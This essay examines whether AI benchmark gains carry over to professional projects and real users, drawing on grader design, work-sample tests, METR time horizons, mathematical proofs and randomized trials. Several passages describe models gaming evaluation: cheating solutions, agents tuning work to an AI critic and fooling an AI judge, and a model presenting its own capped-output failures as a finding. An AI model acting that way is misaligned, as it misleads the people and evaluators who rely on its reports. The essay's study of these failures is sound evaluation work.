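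Other designers have started to test their graders before they test any models. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), engineers wrote 100 requests for changes to 87 open-source projects. Every grader has to give full marks to the reference solution and none to unchanged code. For nearly half of the tasks, it also has to grade extra solutions correctly, including alternative ones, lazy ones and ones designed to cheat. Testing alternative solutions could have caught the Pylint problem, because a correct solution with a different function name would have failed.

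Pigott published only 24 of the tasks, to limit contamination. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. These scores include partial credit, so they don't mean the models completed two thirds of the tasks. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its attempts. Pigott chose the tasks because current models found them hard, so the test shows differences between models well but is a poor guide to how they handle ordinary requests.

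In May 2026, the team behind SWE-bench moved further from bug fixes by announcing ProgramBench, which tests whether models can write substantial programs from scratch. Replit, whose customers build software by giving instructions to an AI agent, has made a benchmark that resembles their work. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes 17 web products that an agent builds through 241 successive requests. Another agent then follows a set of test plans to use each finished product in a browser, and the build passes only if every plan succeeds.

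The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans, but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Both figures can be true because each product has many plans, 32 on average (544 in total). If each plan had an independent 98% chance of success, all 32 would succeed 52% of the time. The 65% therefore matters more to a customer who needs the whole product to work.

That low figure may soon rise. Across three releases of one model family, the share of public products that worked on the first attempt rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost of each build fell by more than half. Replit uses the benchmark to choose the models for its own platform, so it has good reason to check whether the scores predict what its customers get.

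## Do benchmark gains carry over to whole professional projects?

ViBench scores finished software products, but many professionals produce other things. Since 2025, researchers have built several tests that give AI systems professional work and check whether the results are good enough to use. The early results seemed to conflict. In autumn 2025, the best model in one test matched or beat professionals on nearly half of the tasks, while the best agent in another produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of its projects.

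### Three tests of finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. The researchers picked the occupations in these sectors that involve mostly computer work and pay the most in total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. In one, described in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the model plays a police firearms training coordinator who has to write a report for the chief about buying new rifles.

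For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first of seven models, and graders rated its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Some graders may have guessed which work came from a model, since Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work. But a competitor's model came first in OpenAI's test, so favoritism is unlikely to explain the result.

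*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with what the professional delivered. The agent passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent, Manus, passed on six projects, or 2.5%. Professionals charged $1,720 for those six, which is 1.2% of the $143,991 they charged for the whole set, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheaper projects.

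Epoch AI, the research group that reviewed SWE-bench Verified, tests models on its own staff's work in the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model gets a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would, and has one attempt without help. Epoch grades the work against a list of what it would expect from an employee.

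| Test | Source of the tasks | Grader | Standard for a pass | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals' own work in 44 occupations | Experts in the occupation | At least as good as the professional's work | 47.6% (autumn 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects, mostly from freelancers | Three people, by majority vote | A reasonable client would accept it as equal to the professional's work | 15.8% (July 2026) |
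| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from Epoch's own work | Epoch, using a rubric | Meets every item an employee would have to meet | 65% of items on average (October 2026) |

Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1932 on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval in June 2026, according to Latent.Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. That rating compares models with one another, so it doesn't measure how often an expert would prefer Fable 5's work to a professional's.

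### How both results could be right in 2025

GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, and none scored above 2.1% on the index. The gap between results on the two benchmarks is therefore due more to differences between the tests than to the choice of models.

GDPval's designers chose occupations by total wages, so the benchmark includes a lot of reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Mazeika and colleagues say it covers tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. They took their own projects from categories of work that freelancers sell online, where design, audio and video are much more common. But they left out work that people couldn't easily judge on a web page, such as back-end programming. AI agents are good at programming, so leaving it out probably made their index harder for agents than the freelance market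 as a whole.

Another test shows how much the choice of tasks matters. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design and biology, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%, more than a year after models reached near parity on GDPval. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven. That view is reasonable for predicting AI companies' revenue, but GDPval's sample is more useful for learning about ordinary office work.

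File types probably account for much of the gap too. GDPval includes some audio, video and design files, but the index includes a wider range of file types and relies more on such files. An agent can write a decent report without looking at the finished pages, but it can't tell whether an animation works without watching it. Evaluators found incomplete work in 35.7% of the agents' submissions to the index and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent delivered 8 seconds of video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues saw a milder form of this in GPT-5. When they told it to check its work carefully, the share of runs in which it looked at its own files as images rose from 15% to 97%, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

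The index's projects are also longer than GDPval tasks. They take a professional 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, while GDPval tasks average 7 hours. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports later results on the index, found that models did no worse on the longer projects. If this was also true in 2025, length explains little of the difference.

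Both standards require work at least as good as a professional's, but a GDPval grader only has to say which piece of work is better, so neat slides might make up for a mistake. The index's evaluators also have to decide whether a client would accept the work, and a single serious flaw can be enough to reject it.

Pairs of GDPval's expert graders also agreed only 71% of the time, and such disagreement tends to pull scores toward 50%. If we ignore ties and assume that their mistakes were independent, each grader was right about 82% of the time. A model that truly matched professionals on only 2.5% of tasks would then appear to match them on about 19%. Disagreement could therefore inflate a very low score, but not to 47.6%. The index's evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly all the work failed, and two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects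 at random would agree about 95% of the time. More reassuringly, the researchers audited every piece of work that the evaluators had accepted.

Task choice and file types therefore seem to explain most of the gap, and the stricter standard some of the rest. Nobody has measured each factor separately, which would require graders to apply both standards to the same work. Both tests also leave out organizational difficulty, and models did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

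### From 2.5% to 15.8%

By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 15.8% of the index's projects to a professional standard. Claude Opus 4.8 had completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The previous record was 4.17%. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* first reported Fable 5's result as 16.1%. The two figures may describe almost the same results, since 37 of the index's 230 private projects is 16.1% and 38 of all 240 is 15.8%.

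The researchers had also improved the scaffold. Each model now ran in its developer's own coding agent and could also click and type on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. It had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip if it needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. A second agent acted as a demanding client, and the first agent revised its work until the second accepted it or the money ran out.

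The Center for AI Safety reports no result for an older model with the new scaffold, so it's unclear how much of the sixfold rise came from better models. Some 2025 agents might have scored well above 2.5% with that scaffold. Still, Fable 5 completed 38 projects to Opus 4.8's 20, and their setups differed only in budget. That difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it's unlikely to be due to luck.

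A better scaffold also helps a client, who only cares about the finished work. But failed projects cost money too. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $632.60 for the professionals. The actual cost was lower because the researchers set the budget so that most projects wouldn't reach it. A client would also have to look through the rejected work, or find a way to predict which projects the agent could do.

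Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark bets in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that AI's economically useful abilities are growing faster than people's advantages over it. The rise in the Remote Labor Index fits this bet, although Anthropic sells the model that produced most of the rise. Outsiders also can't examine the index's 230 private projects, and Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

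### The judge that was fooled by a picture

Paying people to grade hundreds of projects is expensive, so the researchers built an AI judge. It opened each piece of work in the relevant program, inspected it as a client would, and decided whether to accept it. They adjusted its strictness on four earlier models until its overall acceptance rate was close to the 3.3% that people had given. Then they used it on two models it hadn't seen:

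| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it scored the new models far too high. It accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 15. People had therefore rejected at least 28 of the 43, or about two thirds.

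In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to notice this, and AI agents are still bad at using the programs needed to do this. The Center for AI Safety concludes that an AI judge has the same weaknesses as the agents it grades.

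The new scaffold may have added to the problem. An AI critic had reviewed the new models' work, and the agents had revised it to satisfy the critic. They may have corrected mostly the faults an AI can detect, so the remaining faults would be harder for an AI judge to find. This would be an example of Goodhart's law even if nobody had trained a model to fool the judge. Testing the judge on work from the same models without the critic would show how much this mattered.

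GDPval's automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. But agreement on single comparisons can't show whether the grader will give a new model the right overall score, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

### Why time horizons did not fit

METR uses a different way to describe what AI can do, based on how long tasks take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it can complete half of the time, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

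$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%. A model with a time horizon of 4 hours and a *β* of 1 would complete 88% of one-hour tasks and 12% of 16-hour tasks.

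A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. This measure works only if longer tasks are harder for the model, as they tend to be in programming. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates were the same or slightly higher on longer projects. If a model completes about 16% of projects of every length, its success rate is never 50% at any length, so it has no meaningful time horizon.

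Across different kinds of work, the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard a project is for AI. According to the Center for AI Safety, models still can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person may do quickly, but they can finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

The index's results don't rule out a time horizon within one kind of work. Suppose a model completes 10% of short animation projects and 2% of long ones, and 40% of short web projects and 30% of long ones. If animation makes up 80% of the short projects and 20% of the long ones, and the rest are web projects, the model will complete 16% of all short projects and about 24% of all long ones. Longer projects are harder in both fields, but the model completes a larger share of them overall because most of them are web projects.

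METR's time horizons may therefore be a good guide to progress in software without showing how long a project an AI model can handle in other fields. An architect can't conclude from a model's 16-hour time horizon on software tasks that it can do two days of architectural work.

### A score of 65% that was still a fail

Epoch's test shows how current models do at one workplace. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, each meeting 65% of the rubric. They say Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

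The missing 35% may also be the hardest part of the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models but capped their output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An employee who did this might have completed most of the steps correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but made a chart too cluttered to read easily. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment.

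Epoch tested newer models in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though they had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. OpenAI is more positive about its own model, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Both could be true if OpenAI means well-specified documents of the kind in GDPval, but a company that wants to hand over whole assignments should give more weight to Epoch's result.

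Epoch's result also has weaknesses. Eleven tasks from one research organization can't represent professional work in general, and the people who set the standard are judging models that could replace them. The models had a single attempt, without the feedback a new employee would get on a first draft. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written code they reviewed, so human drafts might not always meet Epoch's standard either.

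The choice of tasks also hides some progress. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If evaluators remove each task that AI masters, no model will ever seem to meet the standard, however much of the job it has taken over. In an earlier version of the test, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, AI agents failed every task, all of them drawn from one researcher's own work, but AI has since taken over at least one routine task at Epoch.

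Some users have also had much better results with the same models. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a month of practical work in which the model trained other models, labeled data and built about a dozen software tools. The article concludes that the model was a fully capable AI engineer, at less than $6 an hour. Latent.Space had early access from OpenAI, chose the projects itself and made no systematic comparison with a person. Its writers were also there to notice mistakes, and an experienced engineer would probably have spotted the output limit that spoiled the experiment at Epoch.

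### Mathematics, where the gains did carry over

The strongest evidence that benchmark gains can carry over comes from mathematics. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* added that the model had already helped solve long-open problems.

In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to seldon.report's *28 November 2026* (2026), Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Michael Rubinstein's team at Waterloo each rebuilt the 76,000-line Lean version on computers with no network connection, and it passed all six checks.

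This was very different from FrontierMath, where somebody already knows the answer to each problem and the model only has to find it. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, or even whether it was true. Anyone who dismissed high FrontierMath scores as exam technique would have badly underestimated what AI was about to do in mathematics.

The sequence doesn't show that training for the benchmark caused the breakthroughs. Developers may have improved mathematical reasoning in general, which would both raise the scores and help with open problems. Either way, the benchmark was a good predictor of the breakthroughs.

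Exact checking may explain why the gains carried over so well. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 5,000 attempts, and Lean can identify it. Developers can use the same check in training to reward a model only for correct proofs. An agent making an animation has no such check. If it kept trying until something like the Remote Labor Index's AI judge approved, most of the approved work could still be unacceptable, and more attempts wouldn't fix that.

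Software fits this pattern too, because tests can check only part of the work. Maintainers rejected many of the changes that passed them. The models Epoch tested also did best on its more clearly defined tasks.

But exact checking can't be the whole explanation. Most of the agents' early successes on the Remote Labor Index were in creative work, such as making logos and sound effects, where no program can decide whether the result is good. Developers have also put a lot of effort into mathematics, and proofs are text, which language models handle better than 3D files. Models can perform unevenly even across subjects with good automatic checks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in programming.

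Even in mathematics, a computer can't check everything. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to make sure the statement means what they think it means. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes another AI proof from autumn 2026, about the theory physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force. Physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the Lean version, but the company still hadn't released the 1,147-page written proof. To use its ideas, other mathematicians and physicists need an explanation they can follow, and Lean can't check whether an explanation is clear.

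The bathroom project on the Remote Labor Index suggests a way to test how much exact checking matters. A program could compare every dimension on the floor plan with the client's measurements, but it couldn't determine whether the pictures of the new room would satisfy the client. If exact checking matters as much as the results in mathematics suggest, AI should reach a professional standard on floor plans well before it does on the pictures.

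## Do benchmark gains carry over when people use the systems?

In the tests of professional projects, the AI worked alone and people judged the result. At work, a lawyer decides what to ask a model and whether to believe the answer, so the final memo depends on both the lawyer and the model.

A model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a person will do with its help. Suppose a lawyer gets 60% of research questions right without AI, a model gets 56% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. With the model's help, a lawyer who always picked the better answer would get 82% right (1 − 0.40 × 0.44), while one who always picked the worse answer would get 34% (0.60 × 0.56).

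### What a randomized trial measures

To find out what difference a tool makes, researchers need to know how people do with it and how the same people would have done without it. If *Y*(1) is a person's result with the tool and *Y*(0) is the result without it, the average effect is

$$\tau = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

Nobody can observe the same person doing the same task for the first time both with and without the tool. A randomized trial assigns the tool by chance, which makes the two groups alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so the difference between their average results is a fair estimate of *τ*. A benchmark can't provide this estimate, even if it includes scores from people, because it compares the model with people instead of comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

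Comparing people who choose to use an AI system with everyone else may not show whether the system helped. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona whose schools offered an AI math tutor called Goblins. Students who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But they may have been more interested in math to begin with, and might have scored just as well without Goblins.

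### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

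The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI.

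The coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the raw difference was 34%. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this using the programmers' own time estimates. The exact figure depends on that adjustment, but other calculations also showed a slowdown.

An earlier trial found the opposite. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, though the margin of error was large. Both results could be right. The Google engineers worked on a task the researchers had chosen, while METR's programmers worked on their own code, which they already knew very well. METR's programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues say people working on small new projects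 or unfamiliar code might still save a lot of time.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

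METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because people had become unwilling to work without AI. More programmers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too. Some programmers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

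In a hypothetical example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 2 hours without AI. The AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, for an overall saving of 23%. If the programmer keeps three of those four out of the trial, the trial will on average find a saving of only about 11%.

METR therefore thinks its new figures probably understate the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the data with assumptions that deliberately favor AI and arrives at a speed-up of about 20%, which its author does not present as a best guess. The 2025 trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting important, daunting, or large open-ended tasks, which AI might have helped with more.

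The change from a slowdown to a possible speed-up is therefore weak evidence of how much the tools improved. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone a fixed task. A fixed task would stop people from holding back work that suits AI, but it would also make the trial more like a benchmark, because the researchers would choose the work.

### Members of the public with a medical question

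In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether AI helps people decide what to do when they are ill. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered.

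When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. In each group of people who used a model, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% had the right course of action. People without a model chose the right action about as often, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the responses from people with a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the responses from people without one would have done so.

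The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete descriptions. In 7 of those, the person added more symptoms later.

People also had trouble using the answers they got. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions people listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing from the models' suggestions at random. Some of the models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

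Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

The researchers also had a language model play the patient, as many designers of interactive benchmarks do. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, much better than real people did. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. A 10-point difference in the simulated success rate for choosing an action corresponded to a difference of only 2 to 3 points among real people, and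 for naming conditions there was no relationship. Barres and colleagues had called it an open question whether AI stand-ins are valid substitutes for people, and the simulated patients in this trial were not.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or panic. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores would lead to better results with real users or only widen the gap between the two.

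### Radiologists reading mammograms

AI did help in a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women having breast X-rays, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. For half of the women, two radiologists read the images in the usual way. For the other half, an AI system assigned the images to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

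Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call AI no worse if the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more. The result met that standard, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

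Interval cancers are a good measure because finding more cancers may not help patients if the extra ones would never have caused harm. The AI also reduced the radiologists' workload, so the hospitals benefited even if the interval cancer rate didn't change.

Results differed in an experiment that used an artificially high share of cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of which showed cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 in real screening. With AI, the share of cancers they found fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. When radiologists had originally read the same examinations during normal screening, they found 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women.

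The radiologists in the experiment had probably become more suspicious because they kept seeing cancer. The AI was set up for normal screening, so it would have made them less suspicious again. A hospital that relied on this experiment might have concluded that AI makes radiologists miss cancers, even though the Swedish trial found the opposite. This is a problem of ecological validity, though the studies may also differ in other ways, such as the AI system and how radiologists used it.

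### Tutors that students didn't use

Three trials of AI tutors published in 2026 had different results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week program for 1,763 students in 48 math classes in Sierra Leone. In half of the classes, teachers planned lessons around Gemini. They introduced the topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a discussion. Math scores in these classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than scores in the other classes, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Google was testing its own product, but another organization wrote and ran the exams, and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

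Students who were already good at math gained the most. Google estimates that a student who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below average would gain only about 0.06.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed struggling students at 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Some grades used the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during compulsory extra math sessions, and others had their usual lessons or used other software. The students with Khanmigo gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as other researchers would expect from Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

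Most students hardly used the tutor. The typical student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practiced, and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Many messages were a word or two. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is "ready to go" for a keen student, but most don't use it that way.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran the third trial at the University of Maryland (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer their students a study assistant based on GPT-4o. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant, and students participated much less in online course activities. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 lower, but this difference was only marginally significant.

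Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the assistant caused the drop in student performance. Only about 15% of the students who could use it ever did, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the whole effect of 0.29 standard deviations came from the students who used the assistant, their performance would have had to fall by an average of 1.9 standard deviations. That would take a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom 3%, which is hard to believe after one or two conversations with a chatbot.

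Bartanen's objection is convincing. The instructors may have changed how they taught once they had the assistant, or the 15 chosen to offer it may have differed from the others by chance. The trial also measured course grades, and a student who posts less in online discussions could lose marks without learning less.

Another university trial had better results and used better exams. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own ways of using AI, and the researchers measured learning mostly through supervised paper exams. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). AI tutoring can therefore work at universities, although this trial doesn't show why it worked better than the one in Maryland.

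### Who used the AI, and how

The main trials differed in much more than the quality of the AI:

| Trial | Who used the AI | How they used it | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Expert programmers | As they liked, on tasks where it was allowed | Time per task | 19% longer |
| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public | Asked whatever they liked | Conditions named and action chosen | Worse on conditions, no clear difference on action |
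| Gommers and colleagues | Radiologists | As a fixed part of every screening | Cancers found at and after screening | More found at screening, no worse afterwards |
| Google | School students in pairs | In lessons planned by teachers | Outside math exam | +0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Struggling school students | When they chose to ask, in compulsory sessions | School district's math test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
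| Liu and colleagues | University students | When they chose to, if at all | Course grades | −0.37 |

The two clearest successes in the table, in Sweden and Sierra Leone, both had a professional in charge and a set routine for when to use the AI. In the medical trial and the two weaker tutor trials, users had to decide for themselves what to ask and what to do with the answer. Professional skill isn't enough by itself, since the programmers were highly skilled and still worked more slowly with AI.

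This pattern could be a coincidence, because the trials also differed in subject, country, model and outcome, and nobody randomly assigned one group a fixed routine and another a free choice. A pair of trials in *Access is Not Enough* (2026) came closer to testing this. Some elementary school students used an AI reading tutor on their own, and others had a person beside them to keep them engaged. Nearly half of those on their own never used the tutor. The helpers raised its use by 1 to 4 minutes a week, but use remained low and, according to Oreopoulos and Low, the students' achievement did not improve. Adding a person therefore doesn't guarantee success, at least when that person only encourages students and doesn't plan the lesson.

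None of the six trials in the table directly tested whether a *gain* on a benchmark carries over to users. That would require randomly assigning some people to an older model and others to a newer one with a higher score. Gemini was upgraded in the last three weeks of the Sierra Leone trial, but every class using it got the upgrade at the same time, so the effect of the new model can't be separated from that of more practice. The medical trial compared three models. Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions on its own, yet it mentioned a relevant one in the most conversations with people (73.2%, against 65.7% for GPT-4o). The margins of error were about 6 points, so that reversal could be chance, but there is no sign that the models' scores predicted which would be most useful.

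*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to a human tutor, one of several AI tutors or no tutor, and measures how much they learn. Overall, students learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. The study adds new AI models as they become available. If students learned more from models with higher benchmark scores, that would be direct evidence that benchmark gains carry over.

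### The price of a trial

Trials are slow. The Swedish trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, but its results on interval cancers came out in January 2026 because the researchers had to wait up to two years after screening to count them. Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024 and published in 2026, when people were using different models. The programmer who described taking part in METR's 2025 trial thought it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later.

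An old result is still useful if its cause has not changed. A better model doesn't make a student more willing to ask for help, but unreliable suggestions partly caused the slowdown that METR estimated. The Tennessee finding may therefore hold for longer than METR's, though this needs to be checked.

Trials also cost a lot. At $150 an hour, METR's 246 tasks would have cost about $74,000 in programmers' pay alone. Small effects require many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *δ* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a simple trial needs about

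$$n = \frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group. That is about 250 for an effect of 0.25, but about 6,300 for an effect of 0.05, which might be all that separates two versions of the same tutor. A developer can run both versions on a benchmark in an afternoon.

Trials in schools need even more people, because students in the same class share a teacher. The confidence interval in Sierra Leone ran from 0.03 to 0.49. A trial that assigned students individually could have achieved the same precision with about 290 students instead of 1,763. Google kept its trial short and let classes use the latest model. This made the results more timely, but it also means they describe a whole program of lessons rather than any particular version of Gemini.

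Each result also comes from a single setting. Sierra Leone has few qualified teachers, so a tutor that helps there may add less in a school with plenty of them. In Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students toward an answer instead of giving it to them. Liu and colleagues tested the assistant as the university had introduced it, and another university could set it up differently. As AI spreads, it also becomes harder to find a control group that doesn't use it, as METR discovered.

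### Pilots and monitoring after release

An organization that only wants to know whether a tool works for its own people can run a smaller trial before buying it for everyone. The Maryland study was one such pilot, which the university's provost requested before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. A law firm could randomly choose half of its new cases for a month, let lawyers use AI on those, and have a partner judge all the memos without knowing which cases allowed AI. The result might not apply to other firms. The firm would also have to watch for lawyers who kept their most tedious cases out of the trial, as METR's programmers did with tedious tasks.

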